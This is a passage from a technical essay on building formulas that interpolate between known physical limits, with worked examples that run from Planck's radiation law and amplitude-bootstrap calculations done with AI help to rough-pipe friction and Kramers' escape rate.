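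y₁ = (a₀^(1/n₁) + B₁x)^(n₁)

y₂ = (y₁^(1/n₂) + B₂x²)^(n₂)

and so on, where a₀ is the value at x = 0. The powers n and amplitudes B come from the expansion at the other end.

Their first example is a quantum particle held by a spring force and a stiffer force of strength g. Its lowest energy is 1/2 when g = 0 and approaches 0.668g^(1/3) when g is large. The large-g limit requires n₁ = 1/3 and B₁ = 0.668³, so the first formula is

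E = (1/8 + 0.298g)^(1/3).

This is the Churchill-Usagi blend with n = 3, but here the exponent follows from assuming that the expression under the root is linear in g. The formula is at most 6.8 percent off. Three further steps, each using one more term of the large-g expansion, reduce the largest error to 2.9, then 1.7, then 1.3 percent. For the polaron, an electron that distorts the crystal it moves through, three steps reduce the error from 10.5 to 1.5 percent. Gluzman and Yukalov note that their formulas are usually least accurate in the intermediate region.

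The method does less well for the wall. Its first step just gives 1/(1 + √π x) again. The second step fails if we start from small x, because no choice of power and amplitude reproduces the 1/x³ term at large x. Starting from large x instead, as they did for the polaron, gives

M ≈ [1 + x(2.731 + 4.601x²)^(3/2)]^(−1/4)

which is 0.468 at x = 1 and at most about 10 percent too high. It uses the same leading terms as the Padé approximants but only one correction, so it has less information to work with. Still, one of the objections to Padé approximants in Gluzman and Yukalov is that they need many terms, and three were enough for the wall.

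More information can also make a formula of this kind worse. For a chain of quantum magnets, a formula derived from large spins gave the energy at spin 1 to within 1.3 percent. Adjusting it to give the exact energy at spin 1/2 as well raised the error at spin 1 to 5 percent. The physicists who tried this suspected that a new physical mechanism appears between spin 1/2 and spin 1, which would make any smooth continuation from one to the other unreliable.

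### Matched asymptotic expansions

Matched asymptotic expansions require less guessing about the behavior between the limits, but they work only if both limiting formulas are accurate in some shared range there. The leading terms of M have no such range. Where they cross, both equal 1, but the exact value of M is 0.584.

A wall of finite thickness L, insulated at the back, does have an overlap if L is much larger than k/h. Until the chill reaches the back, the surface temperature follows M(x). Much later, the surface is nearly as cold as the air, and the small difference that remains is just enough to carry away the heat arriving from inside. We can calculate that heat flow by setting the surface to the temperature of the air. The remaining fraction is then

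M_late = (k/hL)·G(αt/L²)

where G(τ) = 2(e^(−π²τ/4) + e^(−9π²τ/4) + e^(−25π²τ/4) + …).

For small τ, G(τ) approaches 1/√(πτ), and M_late becomes 1/(√π x). This is also the leading term of M(x) for large x. So the two formulas agree as long as the chilled layer is much thicker than k/h and much thinner than the wall. To join them, add them and subtract the part they share, which would otherwise count twice:

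M(x) + M_late − 1/(√π x)

For a wall with hL/k = 100 at the time when αt = L², the full series solution for finite thickness gives an exact fraction of 0.00176. The joined formula gives 0.00170, while M(x) alone gives 0.00564, more than three times the exact value. If hL/k is 10, the joined formula is 28 percent too low at the corresponding time. The method is accurate when the two lengths differ greatly, and physicists can check the overlap before using the result.

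Sometimes the limiting formulas overlap for only part of a problem. *Asymptotic models for transport in large aspect ratio nanopores* (2018) approximates two functions that describe transport through long, narrow pores. For one function, the limiting formulas overlap enough to give a good approximation everywhere. The second function changes too quickly between its two limiting behaviours, so the paper uses a switching function, which turns one formula down and the other up around a chosen point. The result agrees very well with the exact solution when the parameter that the model assumes to be large is large. But a switching function is again an ansatz, because the two limiting formulas don't determine where it should switch or how sharply.

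### Choosing between formulas that all match

Honda also describes an ansatz by the physicist Ashoke Sen that puts a polynomial under a root. For the wall, a cube root can match the same three facts as the first Padé approximant:

M ≈ (1 + 3.385x + 4.639x² + 5.568x³)^(−1/3)

The table compares it with the other formulas for the thick wall. All of them have the correct leading terms at both ends.

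| Formula | Information beyond the leading terms | Value at x = 1 (exact: 0.428) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of reciprocals | None | 0.361 | 16% too low, near x = 1 |
| Churchill-Usagi, n = −1.29 | Exact value at x = 0.56 | 0.417 | 4% too low, near x = 2 |
| Churchill-Usagi, n = −1.36 | Exact value at x = 1 | 0.428 | 5% too high, near x = 0.2 |
| Nested roots | x term | 0.468 | 10% too high, near x = 0.7 |
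| Cube root | x and x² terms | 0.409 | 5% too low, near x = 2 |
| Padé, three coefficients | x and x² terms | 0.431 | 2.3% too high, near x = 4 |
| Padé, three coefficients | x term, no 1/x² term | 0.420 | 1.8% too low, near x = 1.4 |
| Padé, five coefficients | Two corrections at each end | 0.427 | 0.2% too low, near x = 1.5 |

The cube root and the first Padé approximant contain the same information about M, yet they differ by 5 percent at x = 1. Someone without the exact solution could not use the limits to choose between them. Requiring that the surface only cools would not rule out either one, because every formula in the table falls steadily from 1 to 0.

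An additional subleading term usually helps most, if someone can calculate it. A term left out of the fit can also be used as a test. For example, the coefficient of x³ in the exact series for M is −0.752. The first Padé approximant gives −0.704 and the cube root gives −1.581, so this test would favor the Padé approximant, which is in fact the more accurate of the two.

Honda's selection rule similarly adds up how much each candidate differs from the two series, each over the range where that series is still reliable, and picks the candidate with the smallest total. He and his collaborators had earlier tried preferring formulas with little curvature in the middle, but this did not work well in various examples. *Prescription for choosing an interpolating function* (2014) argues that Honda's rule is insufficient too. It tests criteria by measuring how well their scores correlate with the formulas'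 actual errors, which is possible only where the true function is known.

### Adding computed values from the middle

Physicists can also compute a few values in the intermediate regime and fit the formula to them as well as to the limits. *Two-parameter model predictions and θ-point crossover for linear-polymer solutions* (Caracciolo, Mognetti and Pelissetto, 2007) does this for long chain molecules in a solvent. Its dimensionless parameter z measures how strongly the segments of the chains repel one another. At z = 0 a chain can cross itself freely, like a random walk, and at large z it swells to avoid itself. One of the quantities the paper covers is A₂, which describes how interactions between pairs of chains change the osmotic pressure.

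Theory gives A₂ = 4π^(3/2)z(1 − 4.780z + …) for small z, and earlier simulations had found that A₂ approaches 5.500 for large z. Caracciolo and colleagues then simulated chains of 100 to 8,000 steps on a lattice and extrapolated to infinitely long ones. They did this for five values of z, chosen so that A₂ would be close to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The results rose steadily, so they assumed a monotonic function and used

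A₂ = 4π^(3/2)z(1 + d₁z + d₂z² + d₃z³ + d₄z⁴)^(−1/4).

The first correction at small z requires d₁ = 4 × 4.780 = 19.12, and the limit at large z requires d₄ = (4π^(3/2)/5.500)⁴ = 268.96. Fitting the other two coefficients to the five simulated values gives d₂ = 126.8 and d₃ = 332.0.

The formula also agrees with a result that was not used in the fit. For large z it approaches its limit as 5.500 − 1.70/z, and an independent field-theory calculation gives a coefficient of about −1.65. Caracciolo and colleagues call their own value a very rough estimate. Their formula differs by less than 0.3 percent from one based on an earlier large simulation, but by 8 to 12 percent from one published theoretical formula.

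In this case, the limits alone would have done nearly as well. Take a square root instead of a fourth root, and keep only the first correction at small z and the limit at large z:

A₂ ≈ 4π^(3/2)z(1 + 9.56z + 16.4z²)^(−1/2)

This uses no simulated values from the middle, yet it agrees with the fitted formula to within 1 percent at all five values of z, which nobody could have known without doing the simulations.

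Five values were not enough for every quantity in the study. A chain's size also depends on how crowded the solution is, and the second correction for crowding rises with z to a maximum and then becomes negative. The form used for A₂ can't change sign, so Caracciolo and colleagues had to choose another. They warn that the new form is not very precise for z between about 0.5 and 1, because they had too few points there to locate the maximum.

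## When do the limits fix the whole formula?

The known limits determine a formula only if some further fact rules out every other formula that matches them. For the polymer chains, Caracciolo and colleagues got that fact from simulations. Sometimes the fact comes from theory instead, for example a derivation showing that two effects add, or that the answer must be a combination of functions from a finite list.

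### Planck's sum

In October 1900, Max Planck had two laws for heat radiation. Wien's law worked at high frequencies, but Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum had just found that at low frequencies the radiation grows in proportion to the temperature, contradicting Wien's law. The oscillator decoy joins these two cases by adding energies. Planck also added two terms, but in a quantity other than energy.

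Let U be the average energy of an oscillator and S its entropy. Thermodynamics says that dS/dU = 1/T. In modern notation, Wien's law is U = hν·e^(−hν/kT). Solving it for 1/T and differentiating once more with respect to U gives

d²S/dU² = −k/(hνU), so its reciprocal is −hνU/k.

At long wavelengths U = kT, so 1/T = k/U and

d²S/dU² = −k/U², so its reciprocal is −U²/k.

The reciprocal is therefore linear in energy in Wien's regime and quadratic in the long-wave regime. When U is much smaller than hν, the quadratic term is negligible, and when U is much larger, the linear term is. Planck's step amounts to adding the two:

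1/(d²S/dU²) = −(hνU + U²)/k

Turning this over and integrating gives 1/T = (k/hν)·ln(1 + hν/U). The constant of integration is zero because 1/T goes to zero as U grows. Solving for U gives

U = hν/(e^(hν/kT) − 1)

which is the exact law. Planck's October paper had two adjustable constants where this version has h and k. He called his expression for the second derivative by far the simplest of those that make the entropy a logarithmic function of the energy, and he had no physical reason yet for choosing it.

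The sum is also a Churchill-Usagi blend with an exponent of 1. Adding the two terms in quadrature, with an exponent of 2, gives n(x) = 1/sinh x for the average number of quanta, which is right at low frequencies but twice Wien's value at high ones. An exponent of 1 is the only one for which this blend reproduces the leading term of n(x) in both limits. The limits therefore fix the formula, but only if there is already a reason to blend this particular quantity.

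Albert Einstein found such a reason in 1909. The energy of an oscillator in contact with a warm body fluctuates around U, and the variance of these fluctuations is kT²·dU/dT. This is −k times the reciprocal that Planck had been working with. Planck's law therefore implies

variance = hνU + U².

If the energy came in independent quanta of size hν, their number would fluctuate like the number of raindrops hitting a tile, with a variance equal to the mean, which gives an energy variance of hνU. If classical waves with random phases carried the energy, they would sometimes reinforce and sometimes cancel each other, and the variance would be U². Variances from independent causes add, so the total variance, hνU + U², looks as if both causes were at work. The energies can't be added in the same way, because the quanta and the waves describe the same energy, and adding them would count some of it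 twice.

Einstein derived the two terms from Planck's law, so his argument explains the sum but doesn't test it independently. The quantum probabilities behind n(x) provide an independent test, because they make the variance of the number of quanta exactly n + n². The sum still holds in the crossover, where neither term is negligible (at x = 1 they are 0.582 and 0.339).

Planck did not have this argument in 1900, so the formula had to be tested against measurements. Rubens and Kurlbaum compared their data with five formulas: Wien's, Thiesen's, Rayleigh's, one by Otto Lummer and Eugen Jahnke, and Planck's. At their longest wavelength, about 51 micrometres, they varied the temperature of the source from about −188 °C to 1,500 °C, so x ranged from about 3.3 down to 0.16, which covers much of the crossover. Only Planck's formula and Lummer and Jahnke's fit the data. Lummer and Jahnke's has an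 adjustable power of x in its exponential and does not reduce to Wien's law at high frequencies. Rubens and Kurlbaum preferred Planck's because it was simpler.

### A finite list of candidate functions

In particle physics, the limits can fix the whole formula because theorists know in advance which functions the answer can contain. A scattering amplitude gives the probability of each possible outcome when particles collide. Physicists usually calculate it from Feynman diagrams, and each loop they add to the diagrams makes the result more precise. *Transforming the Bootstrap* (2024) explains that this soon becomes intractable because every loop adds an integral over unobserved momenta and the number of diagrams grows factorially.

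In the amplitude bootstrap, physicists write down a trial formula with a finite number of unknown coefficients and use known properties of the amplitude to determine them, instead of calculating Feynman diagrams. So far they have mainly applied this method to planar N=4 super Yang-Mills theory, a simplified relative of the theory of the strong nuclear force. *The Disordered Universe 2025* (2026) lists the inputs as the types of functions that can appear, symmetries, and calculations of special limits. Some of these inputs are established and others are educated guesses.

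Dixon (2025), in *Another 8 loop form factor*, notes that for simple processes the answer at L loops is a polylogarithm of weight 2L. Polylogarithms are a family of functions that includes the logarithm, and the weight roughly counts how many logarithms are multiplied together, so ln x has weight 1 and ln²x has weight 2. If physicists also know where the functions can become infinite or have other singularities, the list of possible functions of a given weight is finite.

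The collision of four gluons at one loop is small enough to work out by hand. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong force. Let s, t and u be the squared energies of the pairs 1-2, 2-3 and 1-3, with incoming and outgoing particles given opposite signs. Gluons have no mass, so s + t + u = 0, and the dimensionless parameter is x = s/t. After removing an infinite part, we need a function F(x) of weight 2. Suppose that its singularities can lie only where s, t or u is zero or infinite. This leaves five candidates:

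F = a·ln²x + b·ln x·ln(1 + x) + c·ln²(1 + x) + d·Li₂(−x) + e·π²

where Li₂(−x) is the dilogarithm, the sum of (−x)^j/j² over all whole numbers j from 1 upwards when x is small.

Relabelling the gluons swaps s and t without changing the physics, so F(1/x) must equal F(x). This requires d = 0 and b = −c, which leaves

F = a·ln²x + c·ln(1 + x)·ln(1 + 1/x) + e·π².

When s is much smaller than t, F approaches ½ln²x + 2π²/3 in the usual normalization, so a = 1/2 and e = 2/3. But c is still free, because its term goes to zero when x is small and, by symmetry, when x is large. If c = 1, the formula matches both limits exactly but is 7 percent too high at x = 1, so even with a list of only five functions, the two limits don't fix the whole formula.

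In the planar theory, the gluons have a fixed cyclic order. The final condition is that F can be singular only when the energy of a pair of neighbouring gluons goes to zero. Since 1 + x = −u/t, the term with c is singular when u = 0, which is where the energy of gluons 1 and 3 goes to zero. These gluons are not neighbours, so c has to be zero.

| Condition | Unknown coefficients left |
|---|---|
| Ansatz of weight 2 | 5 |
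| No change when s and t are swapped | 3 |
| Coefficient of ln²x when s is much smaller than t | 2 |
| Constant term in the same limit | 1 |
| No singularity at u = 0 | 0 |

The limits fixed the formula only together with the list of allowed functions, the symmetry and the rule about singularities. No other combination of those functions meets all these conditions, which is a much stronger result than agreement in the limits alone. But it rules out a wrong formula only if the true answer is a combination of the listed functions.

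If the correct formula can't be built from the list of candidate functions, the conditions will often contradict each other, provided they far outnumber the unknowns. Physicists can also compare the result with a calculation that doesn't use the list. Dixon reports one such comparison for a form factor, which describes how an operator produces particles. The bootstrap result agreed at three loops with a calculation from the underlying integrals.

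### The nine-loop calculation

In 2023, the bootstrap reached eight loops for the amplitude that describes six-gluon scattering. The calculation relied on antipodal duality, a relation between this amplitude and a simpler form factor (Dixon and Li, 2026, *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory*).

In August 2026 Matt von Hippel, a science writer who used to work in the field, challenged AI companies to get to nine loops. He argued in a blog post, *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (4 gravitons, 2026), that the known methods would work in principle but would need far more computing power. Seven weeks later, he described how Anthropic's model Claude had done it in a guest post for the company, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026).

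According to *Some HEP-TH News*, the first prompt just asked for the six-particle amplitude in this theory at nine loops. After that, Anthropic's physicists mostly told the model to keep going and send an update every few hours. The model used the bootstrap methods that Dixon and his collaborators had developed and did not invent a new method.

The model calculated the amplitude in two ways. It bootstrapped the six-particle amplitude directly, and it also bootstrapped the form factor and converted the result using antipodal duality. ITHome's *Anthropic Claude 刷新物理学世界纪录* gives the number of unknowns on the second route:

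| Stage of the form-factor calculation | Unknown coefficients left |
|---|---|
| Earlier method extended to nine loops | 1,850,000 |
| After using antipodal duality to guess part of the answer, and symmetry | 76,000 |
| After all remaining conditions | 0 (a single solution) |

The first system of equations was too large for the computer's memory, so the model looked for a way to shrink it. It solved the smaller system in whole numbers, which avoided rounding errors, and could repeat the calculation with several large primes to catch mistakes. When converted back, the amplitude on just one slice of its range has more than 30 billion terms, compared with 1.67 billion at eight loops.

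The strongest internal check was the comparison of the two routes. 张 (2026), in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, reports that the routes agreed on all of the more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients. A programming mistake on one route would be very unlikely to produce the same wrong coefficients on the other. The comparison also tests the guess based on antipodal duality, assuming the direct route did not use it.

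Outside Anthropic, Lance Dixon received the result on 1 September and confirmed it after about two weeks of checking, according to ITHome. On 17 September, a Chinese group led by Song He posted core data for the same amplitude from two to nine loops. The group used GPT-6 for some of the constraints but built the overall framework themselves. In 4 gravitons' *It Got to My Field* (2026), von Hippel says this group got most of the result at around the same time, with much less help from AI. He discloses that Anthropic paid him for the post and that he has not seen the model's logs.

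These checks are good evidence that the model carried out the bootstrap correctly. They are weaker evidence that the list contained the right functions, because both routes belong to the same research programme and nobody can add up nine-loop Feynman diagrams for comparison. The main evidence for the list is that it worked at lower loops and that so many conditions had a common solution.

Each route also cost only one to two thousand dollars. According to ITHome, the computing for the direct route, apart from running the language model, cost about $100, for 96 processors running for a week. So a model can now carry out a known recipe of this kind cheaply, and the recipe includes enough conditions to determine the formula between the limits.

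### A gluon formula guessed from four cases

Earlier in 2026, a language model proposed a formula for which there was no such recipe. Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, which describes how it spins relative to its direction of motion. Physicists had often presumed that amplitudes with exactly one minus gluon are zero in diagrams without loops. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) showed that there are exceptions.

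Each gluon has a polarization vector, and the amplitude is built from products of these vectors with one another and with the gluons' momenta. The usual argument relies on choosing the vectors so that all of their products with one another are zero, which is possible for generic momenta. Each vector must then be multiplied by a momentum, but a diagram with n gluons contributes at most n − 2 momenta, so the amplitude is zero. The argument fails in a special configuration that Guevara and colleagues call half-collinear, where this choice of vectors would involve dividing by zero. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) also derives the general result and notes the half-collinear exception. Real gluons in ordinary spacetime can't be in this configuration, but it exists for complex momenta or in a space with two time dimensions.

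For this configuration, Guevara and colleagues derived a recursion, a rule that builds the amplitude for n gluons from smaller pieces and is equivalent to adding up the Feynman diagrams. They used it to write out the amplitudes for three, four, five and six gluons. The last of these already had 32 terms. In the region where one gluon comes in and the others go out, all four expressions simplify to short products, and the pattern in these products suggested a formula for any n. GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from OpenAI, was the first to conjecture it:

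A(1…n) = 2^(−(n−2)) × the product, for m from 2 to n − 1, of [sg(m, m+1) + sg(1, 2…m)]

Here each gluon has a vector with two components, and the n vectors add up to zero. The function sg(i, j) is the sign, +1 or −1, of the area that vectors i and j span. In sg(1, 2…m), the second vector is the sum of vectors 2 to m. For three gluons, the formula gives ½[sg(2, 3) + sg(1, 2)]. Each bracket in the formula is 2, 0 or −2, so the amplitude is always 1, 0 or −1.

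Four cases don't prove a formula for every n. If we multiply it by

1 + C(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5)(n − 6)

it still gives the right answer for three, four, five and six gluons, but changes by a factor of 1 + 24C for seven. A limiting case rules this out. Weinberg's soft theorem says what happens when the energy of one gluon goes to zero. If this is gluon n, then

A(1…n) → ½[sg(n−1, n) + sg(n, 1)]·A(1…n−1).

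In the conjectured formula, the last bracket is sg(n−1, n) + sg(1, 2…n−1). Because all the vectors add up to zero, vectors 2 to n − 1 add up to minus the sum of vectors 1 and n, so the second sign becomes sg(n, 1). The last bracket is then the same as the one in the soft theorem, and the other brackets give the formula for one gluon fewer. With the extra factor, the seven-gluon amplitude would reduce to the six-gluon one only if C were zero.

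This limit is unusually informative because the amplitude is constant within each of many regions and jumps at the boundaries between them. If the formula is wrong anywhere in a region that the limit reaches, it is wrong by the same amount right up to the limit. But the soft theorem does not directly test the other regions. The formula also passed several checks that are not limits, including a reflection symmetry and two sets of identities that relate amplitudes with the gluons in different orders.

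A proof from the recursion settled the question. The first step is to show that most of the terms vanish. We can picture the outgoing gluons in a row, each with a position and a positive weight. Any cut through the row gives a difference between the weighted average position on the right and the one on the left. An identity guarantees that for at least one cut, this difference has the same sign as the difference between the positions of the two gluons next to the cut. Each unwanted term contains a factor that is zero at such a cut. The recursion then reduces to a single product, and rewriting that product in terms of signs gives the conjectured formula.

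An internal OpenAI model found the proof. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* reports that the model ran for 12 hours and the physicists then spent a week checking the solution by hand and writing the paper. OpenAI has an interest in the result, and two of the five authors work there, but anyone can check the proof without access to either model. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) has since extended the work to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

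### Carlson's theorem

The gluon formula has to hold only for whole numbers. In other problems, physicists know a quantity at every whole number and need its value or slope between them. Even infinitely many known values do not fix the answer, because sin(πz) is zero at every whole number, so adding any multiple of it leaves those values unchanged. Carlson's theorem gives conditions that rule out such additions.

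Let f(z) be a function of a complex number z, and suppose that

- f is analytic wherever the real part of z is positive, which means that it has a derivative there, and it is continuous up to the imaginary axis;
- in this half of the plane, |f(z)| is never larger than A·e^(τ|z|) for some constants A and τ;
- on the imaginary axis, where z = iy, |f(iy)| is never larger than A·e^(c|y|) for some c smaller than π;
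- f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on are all zero.

Then f is zero everywhere in that half of the plane. To apply the theorem to two candidate formulas, let f be their difference. If the formulas agree at every whole number and f meets the other conditions, they are the same formula. The function sin(πz) narrowly fails the third condition because it grows like e^(π|y|) on the imaginary axis.

The oscillator gives an example. Its probability of holding j quanta is p_j = (1 − e^(−x))e^(−jx). Let P(n) be the sum of p_j^n over all j. When n is a whole number, P(n) is the chance that n separate oscillators all hold the same number of quanta. Adding up the series gives

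P(n) = (1 − e^(−x))^n/(1 − e^(−nx)).

The entropy, in units of k, is minus the slope of P at n = 1, so it depends on values of P between whole numbers. At x = 1, the entropy is 1.041. Adding 0.1·sin(πn) to P leaves every whole-number value the same but changes the slope at n = 1 by −0.314. This raises the entropy to 1.355, which is 30 percent too high.

Carlson's theorem rules out this decoy. Set n = 1 + z, so that the whole numbers start from z = 0. When the real part of z is not negative, |p_j^(1+z)| is at most p_j. The probabilities add up to 1, so |P| is at most 1 in this half of the plane. Any two analytic candidates with this property differ by at most 2, so their difference meets both growth conditions, and there can be only one such formula. The bound follows from the definition of P, so a physicist can establish it before knowing any values between the whole numbers.

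## Which established formulas failed between their limits?

Planck's sum and the gluon formulas came with a further argument that fixed the values between the limits. Many other formulas combine two limits in a simple way without such an argument, and their values in between turned out to be wrong by anything from a few percent to a factor of almost five. In two of the cases below, physicists knew about the missing feature by the time they wrote down the limits, and in another, one of the two "limits" was only an estimate.

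### Gas in a narrow tube

Suppose gas flows slowly through a long round tube because the pressure is slightly higher at one end. The dimensionless parameter is the Knudsen number, Kn = ℓ/D, where ℓ is the mean free path, the average distance a molecule travels between collisions with other molecules, and D is the diameter of the tube. When Kn is small, the molecules collide mostly with one another, and the gas flows like a viscous liquid. When Kn is large, they collide only with the wall, and each molecule moves through the tube independently of the others.

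Let R be the tube's radius, p′ the pressure drop per unit length and v̄ the mean speed of the molecules. Kinetic theory gives a viscosity of about ½ρv̄ℓ, where ρ is the density, so the mass flow in the two limits is

small Kn: πR⁴p′/(4v̄ℓ)

large Kn: 16R³p′/(3v̄)

The collisionless flow doesn't depend on ℓ, which makes it a convenient unit. In this unit, the flow g is 0.074/Kn in the viscous limit and 1 in the collisionless limit. The obvious way to join the two is to add them:

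g = 1 + 0.074/Kn

This formula falls steadily towards 1 as Kn grows, but the real flow passes through a minimum. According to *DSMC investigation of rarefied gas flow through diverging micro- and nanochannels* (2017), Martin Knudsen and Wolfgang Gaede both reported this minimum at a Knudsen number of about 1. The measurements in *Rarefied gas flow in functionalized microchannels* (2023) also show it, followed by a rise to a constant value at large Kn. The real g therefore drops below 1 and then rises back towards it. At Kn = 1, the formula gives 1.074, which is more than 7 percent too high because the correct value is below 1. Any other formula that falls steadily to 1 also fails here, with an error at the minimum at least as large as the depth of the dip.

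The dip exists because a few molecules travel almost parallel to the tube. Without collisions between molecules, these few fly a long way before they hit the wall, and they carry a large share of the flow. At Kn = 1, collisions interrupt many of these flights but are still too rare for the gas to flow efficiently as a body.

Someone who knew only the viscous limit could have noticed a problem with the sum by calculating the next term. A gas doesn't quite stick to the wall. In the simplest estimate, it slips along the wall at a speed equal to ℓ times the rate at which the flow speed rises with distance from the wall. This adds πR³p′/v̄ to the flow, or 0.59 in units of the collisionless flow, so for small Kn

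g ≈ 0.59 + 0.074/Kn.

The sum has 1 in place of 0.59. At Kn = 0.01, this makes it about 5 percent too high, even though its leading term is correct.

Engineers do use the formula with slip, but it levels off at 0.59 instead of 1, which is 41 percent too low in the collisionless limit, and it has no minimum either. *Coupled constitutive relations* (2018) finds that, for gas between two parallel plates, the standard equations of fluid flow always give a flow that falls as Kn rises, with or without slip. The linearised Boltzmann equation, which follows the statistical distribution of molecular speeds, gives a minimum.

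*Analysis of Moment Closures Using φ-Divergences for Rarefied Dynamics with Binary Collisions* (2026) derives an analytical value for the flow of a rarefied gas through a long channel and notes that Knudsen had already reported it. His result therefore already showed that a monotonic formula would be wrong.

The dip also shifts or disappears when a dense gas flows through a very narrow channel. *An efficient discrete unified gas kinetic scheme for strongly inhomogeneous fluids* (2025) simulated a dense gas in square ducts. In a duct about 10 molecular diameters wide, the minimum moved to Kn ≈ 0.1. In a duct half as wide, it disappeared, and the flow rose steadily with Kn. *Bounded flows of dense gases* (2023) likewise finds no minimum in channels five molecular diameters wide or less, and attributes this to slip having a greater effect in such tight channels. A formula for g that contains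 only Kn can't describe all of these cases, because the flow also depends on the ratio of channel width to molecular size.

### Rough pipes

Engineers describe the pressure lost in a pipe by a friction factor f. It depends on the relative roughness k/D, where k is the height of the bumps on the wall, and on the Reynolds number, Re = UD/ν, where U is the mean speed of the fluid and ν is its viscosity divided by its density. Even when the flow is turbulent, a thin layer next to the wall moves smoothly. At low Re, this layer is thick enough to bury the bumps, so a rough pipe behaves like a smooth one. At high Re, the bumps stick out of it and viscosity no longer matters. The laws for these two cases are

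smooth: 1/√f = −2 log₁₀[2.51/(Re√f)]

fully rough: 1/√f = −2 log₁₀[k/(3.71D)]

The Colebrook-White formula joins them by adding the two terms inside the logarithm:

1/√f = −2 log₁₀[k/(3.71D) + 2.51/(Re√f)]

The roughness term is negligible when Re is small, and the viscous term is negligible when Re is large. For a given pipe, f falls steadily towards its fully rough value as Re rises and never goes below it.

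In Johann Nikuradse's experiments of 1932 and 1933, it did. He glued sand to the inside of pipes and measured their friction. *Friction factor for turbulent flow in rough pipes from Heisenberg's closure hypothesis* (2009) uses an analytical reconstruction of his data, in which f has a hump near Re = 4,000, just after the flow turns turbulent. It then falls along the smooth-pipe law into a dip, or "belly", and rises to its final value, which it has reached for practical purposes by Re = 200,000. (With finer sand, the final value comes later.)

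For k/D = 1/1000, the smooth and rough laws cross at Re ≈ 66,500, where both give f = 0.0196 but Colebrook-White gives 0.0232. In Nikuradse's experiments, sand did not affect friction until the grains were about 3.5 times as large as the viscous length ν/(U√(f/8)). At the crossing, the grains are only 3.3 times that length, so a pipe coated with such sand should still follow the smooth law, which makes the Colebrook-White value about 18 percent too high.

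*Turbulent Friction in Rough Pipes and the Energy Spectrum* explains the dip in terms of eddy size. Large eddies break up into smaller ones until viscosity damps the smallest, and the eddies near the bumps carry momentum to the wall. At moderate Re, damping weakens some of the eddies that carry this momentum, which lowers friction. At high Re, damping affects only eddies much smaller than the bumps, and the reduction disappears. In *Roughness-induced critical phenomena in a turbulent flow*, too, the shallow minimum appears only when the calculation includes these damped eddies.

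Nikuradse's dip was already in print when Colebrook and White reported their own experiment in 1937. The usual defence of their formula is that commercial pipes differ from sand-roughened ones. Nikuradse used grains of nearly uniform size, which all begin to add friction at about the same Re. A commercial pipe has bumps of many sizes. The largest begin to add friction while the layer near the wall still covers the rest, so the transition spreads over a wide range of Re and the dip may vanish. If this is right, the formula and Nikuradse's data can both be correct, for different surfaces. The relative roughness k/D alone then isn't enough to describe a pipe, just as Kn alone isn't enough to describe a dense gas in a tight channel.

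*Unified Friction Formulation from Laminar to Fully Rough Turbulent Flow* (2018) reports that later experiments in Oregon and at Princeton, whose Superpipe reaches very high Reynolds numbers, also contradict the monotonic shape. It shows that adding an exponential term can make the Colebrook equation fit Nikuradse's data, and that setting one coefficient in this term to zero restores the original equation. But *Roughness-induced critical phenomena* calls for new experiments to replicate Nikuradse's, because both his data and Colebrook's fit are uncertain. The 18 percent is thus a good estimate of the error for uniform sand, but not for a steel water main.

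### Escape over a barrier

Many chemical reactions resemble a particle escaping from a well over a barrier. Its surroundings kick it at random and slow it by friction. In 1940, the physicist Hendrik Kramers asked how the escape rate depends on the friction strength, γ.

With weak friction, a particle exchanges energy with its surroundings so slowly that it rarely gets enough to cross an energy barrier, and its escape rate is proportional to the friction coefficient γ. With strong friction, it gets enough energy often, but it moves across the barrier so slowly that the rate is proportional to 1/γ. The rate must therefore peak in between, which physicists call the Kramers turnover. *What Rate Theories Compute* (2026) notes that Kramers derived the limits and identified the turnover, but did not find one expression for the whole range.

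The natural unit for the rate is the transition-state rate,

k_TST = (ω/2π)e^(−E/kT)

where E is the height of the barrier and ω is the frequency at which the particle vibrates at the bottom of the well. This rate assumes that the particles in the well stay in thermal equilibrium and that every particle crossing the top escapes for good. For simplicity, take a well and barrier in the shape of a cubic curve, so that the bottom and the top are equally sharply curved. In units of k_TST, Kramers' limits are then

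weak friction: Δ, with Δ = 7.2(E/kT)(γ/ω)

strong friction: ω/γ

Here Δ is the energy, in units of kT, that a particle loses to friction on one round trip through the well when it has just enough energy to reach the top of the barrier. If the barrier is 10kT high, Δ = 72γ/ω.

As with the cooling wall, the usual way to join these limits is to add their reciprocals. A reciprocal rate is an average waiting time, so this adds the time needed to gain the energy and the time needed to cross the barrier. At γ = 0.1ω, the formula gives 4.2, which is impossible because the transition-state rate is an upper bound, as *Kramers's escape rate problem within a non-Markovian description* (2019) points out. The formula has the right limits and a single maximum, but it breaks a bound that can be checked without knowing the correct rate.

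Kramers also had a better formula for moderate-to-strong friction. It multiplies k_TST by

K = √(1 + (γ/2ω)²) − γ/2ω,

which is close to ω/γ for strong friction and approaches 1 as friction becomes weak. On its own, it misses the weak-friction limit completely, because the true rate goes to zero there. But it can replace ω/γ in the sum of reciprocals, and the result then stays below the transition-state rate.

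*Improvements to Kramers Turnover Theory* (2013) describes a formula that V. I. Mel'nikov and S. V. Meshkov published in 1986 as an important milestone in solving the turnover problem. It is a product of three factors:

k = k_TST × K × A(Δ)

The depopulation factor, A, takes into account that the well is short of particles near the top of the barrier, since those particles escape before the surroundings can replace them. It can be written as

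A(Δ) = exp[−Σ erfc(½√(jΔ))/j]

where the sum runs over j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For small Δ it is close to Δ(1 − 0.82√Δ), and for large Δ it goes to 1.

The table compares the formulas for a barrier of 10kT. All rates are in units of k_TST.

| γ/ω | Mel'nikov-Meshkov | Reciprocal sum of the two limits | Reciprocal sum with K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.058 | 0.072 (25% too high) | 0.067 (16% too high) |
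| 0.01 | 0.358 | 0.715 (twice as high) | 0.418 (17% too high) |
| 0.1 | 0.894 | 4.19 (4.7 times as high) | 0.840 (6% too low) |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.986 (60% too high) | 0.613 (1% too low) |
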